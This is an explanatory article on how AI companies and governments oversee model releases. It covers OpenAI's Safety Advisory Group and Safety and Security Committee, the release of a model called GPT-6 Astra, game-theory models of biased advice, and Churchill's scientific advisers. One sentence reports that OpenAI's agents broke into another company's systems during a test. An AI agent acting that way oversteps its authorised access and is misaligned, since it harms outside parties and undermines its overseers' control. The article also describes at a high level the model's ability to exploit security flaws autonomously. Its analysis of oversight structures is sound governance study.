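# Independent safety review bodies and executive advisers in AI companies and governments

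## What review bodies and executive advisers do

A review body is a group or office with a written mandate to assess risk independently of the people who want a project to go ahead. AI companies have set up review bodies ranging from staff groups that examine test results to board committees, and governments have opened offices that test the companies' models. The chief executives and heads of government who make the decisions also take advice from executive advisers, whom they choose themselves and who have no independent mandate or protected tenure. A president's technology adviser usually fits this description, as does a colleague whom a chief executive calls before every big decision. Review bodies and executive advisers often try to influence the same decision, and the review body does not necessarily have more influence because it has a written mandate.

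### One release decision

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful case because the stakes were high and the company published a good deal about it. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did reach its Critical level, meaning that with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person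 guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later and planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

The staff who test the model are the first to inform such a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, contains their results. In one test, OpenAI's experts set Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no hints. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the public version's protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. These results are mixed, and one of OpenAI's two tests for the Critical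 level is whether a model can exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so somebody had to judge how many systems count as "many". It is a little unclear who does this work now. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

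The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The SAG reviews whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, as OpenAI explained when it revised its policy on severe risks. Under that policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject what the SAG recommends. The final call on whether a model is safe enough to release belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

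Altman can consult anyone he likes before making that decision. The people a chief executive consults might run products, sales or research, or be lawyers, investors or old friends. None of them needs a mandate to give an opinion, and these conversations leave little public record.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above the chief executive, oversees safety across the company and can halt a release. It became an independent oversight committee in September 2024, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, under changes OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman had sat on it until then, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

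Government testers may also get access to the model. Quartz reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US government access to new models before and after public release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests frontier models, the most capable ones. Testers with access can tell the company and their own ministers what they found, but access alone does not give them any say over the release.

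### Being heard and being able to stop things

The people in this sequence hold different formal powers. The SAG has consultative power, which is the right to be heard before a decision but not to stop it. The SSC has, at least on paper, a veto, which is the power to stop or delay a decision until the project meets certain conditions. Altman's circle has neither power, and a government tester has neither unless a law or contract grants one.

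Even the SAG's consultative power may be less firm than it sounds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, says that the written justification for accepting a model's risks draws on the SAG's recommendations "as available and appropriate". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This could just be loose drafting, but the SAG has consultative power only if management must consult it.

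The SAG is hard to classify for another reason. OpenAI created it in a trial version of the Preparedness Framework to bring together expertise from across the company and help both its leadership and its board. Under that version, the chief executive appointed the members for one-year terms and could overrule them, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. So the group had a written mandate, like a review body, but its members owed their positions to the chief executive, like executive advisers.

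### Company terms and their government counterparts

Shareholders own a typical company, a board of directors governs it, and a chief executive manages it. The board can replace the chief executive. Most directors work part-time, so boards rely on other people for expertise and delegate detailed work to board committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject, such as audit or risk.

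The large AI developers have added to this ordinary structure. OpenAI's commercial business has a nonprofit parent, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation that controls it. The Foundation holds only 26% of the business, Stokel-Walker reports, but it can appoint and remove every director. The business is also a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is, so its directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This duty is rarely clear-cut and leaves directors a lot of discretion, so much depends on who they are.

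At Anthropic a separate trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elects and removes a majority of them.

Governments have rough equivalents. An agency is a standing office with its own staff, budget and duties, usually inside a department. An advisory committee is a panel, often of outside experts, that meets from time to time and makes recommendations. An adviser in the leader's office works for the president or prime minister personally and can lose the post at any time. One difference from companies is that a legislature can give an agency powers that the head of government cannot simply take back, whereas a chief executive who sets up a staff group can usually rewrite its terms.

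| Body | Who created it | To whom it reports | What it may decide or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends approval, more tests or stronger safeguards |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | OpenAI's board | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Oversees safety and can halt a release |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Anthropic | Its own trustees | Elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors |
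| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | Department of Commerce | Tests models and works on standards |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government | UK government | Tests frontier models |

### What counts as influence

A body's influence is the difference it makes to decisions, compared with what the leader would have decided without it. Suppose a committee reviews ten releases, clears nine and asks for a delay to the tenth, and the chief executive agrees every time. If the chief executive already meant to delay the tenth and release the rest, the committee had no influence on those ten decisions, despite its perfect record. A committee that never blocks anything may still have a large influence, because product teams drop the plans they expect it to refuse. An outsider can therefore learn rather little from counting vetoes, and more from cases where the body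 and the leader started out disagreeing.

A board seat is limited evidence of influence over a company. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker recounts that he was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An official title is even weaker evidence. Axon, which makes tasers, had had an ethics board for about three years when it announced a plan for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first. Nine of the board's eleven members then resigned.

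Published reports contain some detail, but neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which came out on release day, names the SAG, the SSC or any other body that reviewed the decision. The SSC may have insisted on the delay, or management may have chosen it unprompted after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI does tie a two-week pause in some of its training to that incident, but the public account is consistent with either explanation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the SSC six days after the release, asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). That seems the right standard for the committee too, but it is hard to apply when outsiders cannot see what the committee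 asked for.

### Designing a review body

Whoever sets up a review body has to decide on its responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision rules and resources. Companies have made very different choices on each.

Some bodies only give occasional advice, for example on research priorities or a military partnership. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council does more by recommending whether work on a model should continue and on what terms. The LTBT has still more power because it can choose directors, but this works slowly and gives it no direct control over upcoming releases.

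The main choice of legal form is between a group inside the company and a separate entity outside it. Insiders know whom to ask and hear of problems early, but management can dismiss them or close the group. Outsiders can disagree with management more freely but have to work harder to get information. How enforceable a body's rights are depends on where they come from. If a company agrees by contract to follow an outside board's rulings and then breaks the contract, it will typically owe compensation, but the board cannot force it to comply. Rights that come from the company's charter or a special class of shares are generally enforceable, but few companies will want to give away power on those terms.

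A review body needs rules for who picks its first members and their successors. Google announced an external advisory council on AI and closed it a week later, after protests over two of its appointees. A body that chooses its own later members is harder for the company to influence, and members can speak more freely if nobody can remove them for the substance of their judgments.

Decision rules that require a high quorum or a large majority can leave a review body unable to act. Deadlock stops a release that needs the body's approval, but not one that goes ahead unless the body objects. A body that can meet only when the company calls a meeting may also be unable to act in an emergency.

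Resources include money, information and outside expertise. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on Facebook and Instagram content, is funded by a trust that Meta pays into several years in advance. This makes it harder for Meta to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's budget. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, with two official meetings a year. That may be enough for general advice, but it would not be enough to check the safety case for a model like Astra.

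### Four conditions of influence

Even if a founder gets all of this right, the body may have little effect, for instance because the founder asks its opinion too late. A body's influence depends on its authority, its place in the sequence of decisions, evidence, and its tenure and money.

Authority is what the body may do when it disagrees, which can range from writing a memo to stopping the project.

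Place in the sequence means whether the body gives its view while the plan can still change. OpenAI deployed Astra internally, for its own staff to use, before launching it, so a body that reviewed only the public release would have missed an earlier decision. Executive advisers often give their view early enough, because they hear about plans while the leader is still forming them.

Review bodies differ in whether they can gather their own evidence or see only what management passes on. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work temporarily inside the company with access to its systems or staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

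Tenure and funding determine whether people can give unwelcome advice without losing their posts or budgets, and this applies as much to the staff who supply the evidence as to the committee members who read it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications around their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They addressed the letter, which gives only their side of the story, to the SSC, the SAG and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety at the company.

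## Why leaders rely on advisers they choose

Reviewers who fear for their jobs have a reason to soften their advice. But a leader may also pass over reviewers who are secure, honest and well informed, and listen to a friend who knows less. Sometimes the reason is vanity, but economists and political scientists have shown that a rational leader would often do the same, and their models specify when this makes sense.

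### Advice from someone who wants something different

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows something the leader needs to know but has somewhat different aims. The adviser sends a message and the leader acts on it. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the adviser loses nothing by sending a message and the leader cannot check it.

Suppose a chief executive must decide how long to delay a release, up to a year. Her ideal delay depends on how dangerous the AI model is, and every length in that range is equally likely. The company's reviewers know her ideal delay, but she does not. They worry more about accidents than she does, so they always want a delay that is a fixed b years longer than her ideal, and she knows this. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual delay and the one it wants, so large gaps matter far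 more than small ones.

If the leader took every report at face value, the reviewers would add b, the extra delay they want, to the true figure. She would learn to subtract it, they would add more, and soon their reports would be uninformative. Vague messages are more credible. If the reviewers can say only "short" or "long", they have no reason to say "long" when the best delay is very short, because she would then choose a longer delay than even they want.

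The exact limit takes a little algebra, which both Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, and Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, work through. Divide the year into N intervals, and let the reviewers report only which interval contains the best delay. The chief executive then picks the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary between two intervals the reviewers must be indifferent between the two midpoints, since otherwise they would misreport cases close to the boundary. They want b more than the boundary value, and this leaves them indifferent only if the upper interval is wider than the lower one by exactly 4b. If the shortest interval has width w, the widths are therefore w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and they must add up to one year:

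Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be positive, the reviewers can credibly send N different messages only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The table shows the results for three values of b, assuming the reviewers send as many different messages as they credibly can.

| Extra delay the reviewers want (b) | Messages that inform | Cut in the chief executive's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (under three weeks) | Three: below 7 weeks, 7 to 24 weeks, above 24 weeks | 81% |
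| 0.2 (about ten weeks) | Two: below 5 weeks, above 5 weeks | 27% |
| 0.25 or more (at least 13 weeks) | None | 0% |

The reviewers know the exact answer in every row. By the last row their knowledge is no use to her, even though she and the reviewers disagree by only three months and both want longer delays for more dangerous models.

She could instead ask a friend who shares her aims exactly but can tell only whether the best delay is above or below six months. His advice would cut her expected loss by 75%, far more than advice from a body that knows the precise answer but wants a delay ten weeks longer than is best for her. In this model, her uncertainty raises the reviewers' expected loss as much as her own. But promising to be honest wouldn't help them, because she knows they would be tempted to break the promise.

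These results depend on strong assumptions. Shared aims make informative advice possible but do not guarantee it. *Signaling Games* (2007), a survey by Sobel, points out that there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser's words mean nothing and the leader ignores them, even if the two want exactly the same thing. However, in the experiment in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium predicts, and receivers relied more on what they heard. So a real review body with a known lean towards caution probably keeps more of its influence than the table suggests.

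The leader can also check some kinds of advice. *Signaling Games* gives the example of a pianist who can prove she plays at least as well as her performance, but can't prove she plays no better, since she might have held back. Tests of AI models have a similar asymmetry. When OpenAI's testers got a working browser attack out of Astra, they could show management that the model was at least that capable. A failed attack would have been much weaker evidence of safety. A review body therefore makes its strongest case when it can demonstrate a danger, and a weaker one when it has to say how much testing is enough, which is mostly a matter of judgment.

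Wolitzky notes that a leader who can commit to a decision rule beforehand can also use more of what the adviser knows. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser shades the message because the leader always does what seems best to her after hearing it. A company that decides in advance which test results will delay a release gives its testers less reason to shade their reports, provided it keeps to the rule.

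### Why a biased adviser can be the better source

Even honest advisers may give poor information, because a recommendation reduces a complicated question to a few words. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, studied how a rational leader should use such imperfect advice and found that in some reasonable circumstances she should seek out sources that share her leanings. He did not need to assume that biased advice is easier to obtain or more pleasant to hear.

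Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and that a cautious review body and a permissive adviser both assess it honestly. The review body says "hold" for every unsafe model and for 40% of safe ones. The adviser says "hold" for 60% of unsafe models and only 5% of safe ones.

Out of 100 models, the body says "hold" for all 20 unsafe ones and 32 of the 80 safe ones, so the chance that a model is unsafe when the body says "hold" is 20/52, or 0.38. The adviser says "hold" for 12 unsafe models and 4 safe ones, so the chance when the adviser says "hold" is 12/16, or 0.75. A leader who thinks releasing an unsafe model is as bad as holding back a safe one should hold a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is above 0.5. She should therefore act on the adviser's "hold" and ignore the body's.

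| | Cautious body | Permissive adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after "hold" | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Chance of danger after "go" | 0 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss if both errors cost 1 | 0.20 (she ignores the advice) | 0.12 |
| Expected loss if an unsafe release costs 4 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

If an unsafe release is four times as bad as a needless delay, the probability of a model being unsafe above which the leader should delay its release falls from 0.5 to 0.2. She should then act on a "hold" from either source. The review body is the better one to consult, because the adviser lets 8 unsafe models in 100 through and an unsafe release is now the worse mistake.

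Whose advice is more useful depends on how bad an unsafe release is compared with a needless delay. If it is less than 1.6 times as bad, the leader should ignore the body. Between 1.6 and 3.5 times, the body's advice is useful, but the adviser's is more useful. Above 3.5 times, the body's advice is more useful, and above 9.5 times the permissive adviser's becomes useless, because the leader should hold the model even when he says "go".

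The argument therefore depends on how the leader weighs the two errors, and she may not weigh them as other people would. A needless delay reduces the company's revenue and may end its lead over competitors, while much of the harm from an unsafe release would fall on people outside the company. If her ratio is 1 and the public's is 10, it is rational for her to ignore the body, but the public still has good reason to want her to listen. Calvert's argument explains why leaders choose advisers like themselves, but it can't show that other people should welcome that choice.

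The example also suggests that a review body could avoid being ignored by raising fewer false alarms. If it objected to fewer than 25% of safe models, rather than 40%, a leader who weighs both errors equally would start to act on its "hold". Below 15%, the leader would prefer the body to the adviser. This assumes that the body can cut its false alarms without missing any unsafe models. In practice it would probably miss some, and a body that misses dangers to stay credible may not be worth having.

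Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's reasoning to foreign policy and emphasised what a leader learns from surprising advice. When an adviser who nearly always favours a project opposes it, the leader gets an unusually clear warning of a kind that a neutral adviser cannot give. But by the same logic, the biased adviser's approval should hardly change the leader's view, since she could have predicted it.

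Montanari and Nunnari (2019) tested this theory in an online experiment in which participants chose one of two sources with opposite biases before guessing an unknown fact. When the sources were equally reliable, participants chose the one that leaned towards what they already had reason to believe about two-thirds of the time, as the theory predicts. When the opposing source was more reliable, only about a quarter chose the like-minded one, even in cases where the like-minded source was still the better choice. This is mildly encouraging for review bodies, because a reputation for accuracy seems to matter more than the theory implies. However, participants had only a dollar or so at stake, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was, which chief executives usually have to guess.

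Leaders also need advice that helps them persuade other people. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's work by modelling a policy maker who needs parliament to approve a project. The project's value to each person is that person's own leaning plus a common benefit that only the adviser observes. To learn about the benefit, the policy maker should pick an adviser whose leaning matches hers, but to convince a sceptical parliament, she should pick one whose leaning is closer to that of its median member.

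When t = 1 and a policy maker leans 0.2 in favour of a project, an endorsement from an adviser who shares her leaning should lead parliament to expect a common benefit of 0.4. A member who leans more than 0.4 against the project will still vote no. An endorsement from an adviser who leans 0.4 against the project implies an expected benefit of 0.7. The sceptic's approval is stronger evidence of a benefit because he is harder to please, but he will also reject some projects that the policy maker would want.

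AI companies answer to regulators, customers and investors, somewhat as governments answer to parliaments. A chief executive might therefore keep a cautious review body for its endorsement while relying on someone else for advice. The body would then matter to the company but could still have little influence on its decisions.

### Churchill's two scientists

British air policy in the Second World War is a good test of these ideas because a committee of scientists and a leader's friend gave conflicting advice, and the war later showed who was right. Henry Tizard, a chemist, chaired the Air Ministry's scientific committee on air defence in the 1930s. Frederick Lindemann (later Lord Cherwell), an Oxford physicist and friend of Winston Churchill, sat on the committee for a time and promoted gadgets such as air-to-air bombing, but the other members overruled him (The Spectator, 1961). When Churchill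 became prime minister in 1940, he brought Lindemann with him, and Tizard lost his position.

C. P. Snow, a novelist who had worked as a scientific administrator during the war, made the rivalry famous in his book *Science and Government*. His main example is a paper Lindemann circulated early in 1942, which estimated that British bombers could soon destroy half of all the houses in Germany's larger towns if they concentrated on working-class housing. Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*, in a passage that credits Snow, says Tizard calculated that the estimate was five times too high, while Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had served on his committee, put it at six times. It adds that the bombing survey after the war found the estimate had been ten times too high. Tizard and Blackett had therefore also overestimated the destruction, but by much less than Lindemann. Taken literally, these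 factors mean that Lindemann expected 50% of the houses to be destroyed, Tizard 10% and Blackett about 8%, when the true figure was 5%.

Lindemann won the argument anyway. This is roughly what the models predict, given that both men were keen to take the war to Germany. Churchill was also badly placed to judge the arithmetic. He had only a shaky grasp of science, according to The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*, and had twice failed the entrance exam for the army's officer school because of his mathematics. Lindemann both advised him on the numbers and ran the prime minister's own statistical section, which produced many of them.

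But the models don't justify what Churchill did. On Myers's logic, a leader learns very little when an enthusiast for bombing recommends bombing, so Lindemann's paper should have had little influence on Churchill. The paper also wasn't really cheap talk, because it rested on a calculation that could be checked. Two eminent scientists said the calculation was wrong by a factor of five or six, and Churchill could have asked someone with no stake in the matter to go through the figures.

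A dispute in June 1940 went the other way. R. V. Jones, a young physicist in air intelligence who had studied under Lindemann, argued that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets in Britain. Tizard doubted it. Lindemann also had doubts at first, but Jones persuaded him, and Lindemann took the matter to Churchill, who heard Jones in person. British aircraft searched for the beams and found them, which gave Britain the chance to disrupt them. A committee chaired by a sceptic might have taken much longer to act.

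Jones was an official doing his job, and Lindemann helped mainly by getting him a hearing. An executive adviser who is willing to take findings to the leader can therefore be useful to the people who assess risks, but the adviser also decides which findings to take.

Historians have also objected to Snow's version of events. Snow sided with Tizard, and he and Blackett did much to shape how people remembered the feud. Blackett was not neutral either, since he had taken part in the dispute and thought area bombing wrong as well as ineffective. The Air Ministry had already directed Bomber Command to attack the morale of German civilians in February 1942, some weeks before Lindemann's paper. Britain would probably have bombed German cities without Lindemann, so he may have had less influence than Snow thought. His paper may still have helped the campaign keep its aircraft and political support.

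Each scientist was right in one of the two disputes, so Churchill's trust in Lindemann was a poor guide to which of them was right on a given question. Two disputes are too few to show whether committees or friends give better advice in general.

### The case for letting leaders choose

Leaders have long worried about depending on experts. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who thought rulers had to find a way to use experts' knowledge "without having to abdicate in their favor". A leader who can talk only to people she didn't choose and can't dismiss may end up ratifying their decisions.

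A leader can show a half-formed plan to an adviser she trusts without worrying that he will leak it or put an objection on record. She can also get an answer from him the same evening, whereas a committee needs papers and a meeting. Speed matters less for a release that a company has planned for months, but it would matter a lot if a model were already causing harm.

The strongest argument for letting leaders choose their advisers is probably accountability. Voters can remove a president, and directors can remove a chief executive, but neither can easily remove an expert on a protected contract. It seems unfair to hold a leader responsible for results while denying her a say in who advises her. The political scientist Terry Moe, whose work Migrow and colleagues discuss, argued in 1985 that presidents need "responsive competence" to meet voters' expectations, and that experienced officials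 may not be responsive enough. However, Krause and O'Connell reported in 2019 that in top American executive posts, loyalty tends to displace expertise in the policy concerned.

The accountability argument is weaker for AI companies than for elected governments. In 2023, investors and staff helped reverse the removal of Sam Altman within days, so directors may find it hard to hold a popular chief executive to account. Many of the people a dangerous model could hurt also have no vote in the company.

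Migrow and colleagues found that compromising by consulting both the friend and the expert can backfire. In their model, the leader has some information of her own and can pay to consult one or both advisers. The expert is better informed than the friend but more biased, meaning that the expert's aims are further from hers. If both advisers' biases are small, she should consult both. If the expert's bias is larger, she should consult only the expert, and if it is larger still, only the friend.

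An adviser tells the truth when a lie would push the leader past the decision the adviser wants. The more people the leader listens to, the less any single message moves her, and the safer it becomes to exaggerate. In the simple case where both advisers are as well informed as the leader, an adviser will be honest with a bias of up to 0.125 if she consults him alone, but only up to 0.1 if she also consults another truthful adviser. So a chief executive who starts asking an old friend about releases might find that her reviewers become less candid, even though she has taken nothing away from them.

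### Making rival advisers argue

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the Stanford political scientist Alexander George (1972) accepted that people in different parts of an organisation would push for different policies, and proposed turning these conflicts into a balanced debate in front of the leader. She would have to make sure that each serious option had an advocate, and even out or compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, such as staff and information. She would also have to watch for faults in the process and correct them before they distorted her choice.

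This leaves the decision with the leader, so it is consistent with most of the case for letting her choose her advisers. She can keep a friend as an adviser, but he has to make his case in front of people who disagree with him. Under this arrangement, Tizard and Blackett would have presented their figures to Churchill with Lindemann in the room during the bombing dispute of 1942, and they would have had a staff to match his statistical section.

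The earlier numerical example shows why this could help. A leader who weighed both errors equally did best to ignore the cautious body and follow the permissive adviser, with an expected loss of 0.12. If the two make their mistakes independently and she holds a model only when both say "hold", her expected loss falls to 0.096. The body's "go" is completely reliable, so following it lets her release some of the safe models that the adviser would have stopped. But if an unsafe release is four times as bad as a delay, the adviser adds nothing to what the body already tells her.

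Later work on cheap talk gives George some support. If two advisers both know the truth and the leader can respond to conflicting reports in a way that both dislike, each may do best to be honest. This result is fragile, because real advisers see slightly different things and will sometimes disagree even when both are honest. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017) allows for this noise and finds that the leader can no longer learn everything, but that she does well to consult advisers whose biases are small and point in opposite directions. A slightly cautious review body and a slightly impatient head of product would fit that description, but two people with extreme and opposite views probably wouldn't, even if they debated vigorously.

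George's evidence came from a few foreign policy decisions. In *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, George (1972) answered Destler's (1972) criticism of the proposal by pointing to the useful role that multiple advocacy had played over Indochina in 1954, when the United States decided against intervening to save the French, and in the Cuban missile crisis. Both cases turned out well, but it is hard to know how much the debates contributed. An alternative that takes less effort is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option whatever he thinks of it. According to *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a review of three decades of research, this helps somewhat against conformity but is difficult to do well.

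George's system also needs someone to run it, whom scholars call the custodian. The custodian has to make sure the leader hears every side, and so needs to stay out of the argument. Moens, in *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, studied how this worked under President Carter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was well placed to act as an honest broker between departments, but Moens describes how he became an advocate himself in decisions on arms control, the Horn of Africa, China and Iran. This happens because the person who manages the debate sees the leader every day and usually has opinions, which the leader often wants to hear.

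A chief executive's chief of staff would face the same temptation. The debates also take place only because the leader wants them, so she can stop holding them whenever the reviewers' side becomes inconvenient.

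## Who can stop a release inside an AI company

A chief executive can end a debate she set up herself more easily than a review whose power comes from someone else. OpenAI is the clearest example among AI companies, because an agreement with the state of California lets the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of its parent charity halt a release. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) first assesses a new model and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman or a designated alternative then decides whether to release it, after which the SSC may intervene.

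### The staff group and the chief executive

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has to judge how a new model could cause severe harm, whether its capabilities have crossed one of the company's risk thresholds, and whether its safeguards are good enough. Only company policy requires management to hear the group before deciding.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, has more legal force than the Preparedness Framework because the company faces penalties under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, if it doesn't follow the newer document. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found the newer framework weaker in several ways. It does not make the SAG responsible for the judgments above, and it leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches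 the Critical level. It also says OpenAI "may" ask outsiders for input, whereas the Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with outside testers. Both documents are public, so anyone can check the comparison. If Altman released a model without waiting for the SAG, he would be breaking OpenAI's own policy but perhaps not the law.

OpenAI had also let the Preparedness Framework fall out of date. The company promised to review it at least once a year, but by early September 2026 it had not revised it since April 2025. That version predates the restructuring and doesn't mention the SSC's power to halt a release. It also contains no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. On 18 August the company promised to write them, and it slowed some of its training in the meantime. On 1 September it announced that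 Astra had reached the Critical level, but the framework still lacked the safeguards.

This gap probably weakened the SAG more than anyone else in the chain. The group presumably had to judge whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient while the company was still working out what they should be.

### How the committee got its veto

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to make recommendations on safety and security. CEO Sam Altman was a member, so he helped review decisions he would later make himself. The committee spent its first 90 days examining the company's safety processes. That September, OpenAI adopted its recommendations, including one to make the committee independent.

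Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief them on the safety tests for each major release. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a launch until the company had dealt with its concerns.

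At that stage the board had given the committee its power and could take it back. This changed when OpenAI decided to restructure to raise capital more easily. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, so Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California could both object. Under Delaware law Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

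Both attorneys general allowed a revised plan in October 2025 in return for commitments, many of them about safety. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation. Jennings attached her conditions to a formal statement that she did not object. Bonta put his in a six-page agreement with the company, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

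Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He was probably right about the powers. The main change is that someone outside the company can now go to court if OpenAI doesn't honor them.

### What the memorandum covers

The SSC oversees the "safety and security processes and practices" that OpenAI and the companies it controls use to develop and deploy models. It can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a release, even where the company's own thresholds would allow the release. It can also object to dangers that no threshold covers. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns include the effects of chatbots on people's mental health, as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

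Bonta also required the Foundation and the business to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over what the business does on safety and security. This could be stronger than a power to halt, because the business would have to wait for approval before acting. But that depends largely on the contract's wording, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has neither published the contract nor explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". It is also unclear whether the committee could stop a training run or a dangerous test. It oversees model development, but the strongest measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release.

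Another paragraph requires the directors of the business to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If the directors followed this rule strictly, it would do much to fix the problem of leaders who give too little weight to harm outside the company. But it is hard to prove what a director considered. The rule also covers the board and the SSC without mentioning the company's managers. Altman is both a director and chief executive, so it is a little unclear whether the rule applies to him when he decides on a release.

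Kolter, the SSC's chair, has better access to information than an ordinary outsider. He can't be a director of the business, but he may attend every meeting of its board and the board's committees. He also receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about AI safety. These rights only give him access to what the directors are told, so they won't help him find out about a failed test if managers don't report it to the board.

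A less prominent paragraph that might turn out to be more useful requires the business to give the Foundation, free of charge, whatever staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In principle the SSC could use this to get its own testers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the business, and the SSC's members all work part-time. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, he replied that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

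The memorandum has no end date. Either side can end it only with the other's written consent, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes. But the Foundation controls the business only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board could give them up.

The notice rules are also weaker for the SSC than for other parts of the structure. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the deal. Before a material change to the committee's authority, it need only give "advance notice", with no minimum period, and that paragraph does not require his consent. He could still argue that abolishing the power to halt releases would be a breach, because OpenAI agreed that the committee "will continue to have" that power. A smaller change, such as a short deadline for objections,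 would be harder to challenge.

Some critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit's control would matter. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

### What the committee has done

In the autumn of 2025, there was little public evidence of whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one. When O'Brien asked Kolter, he declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

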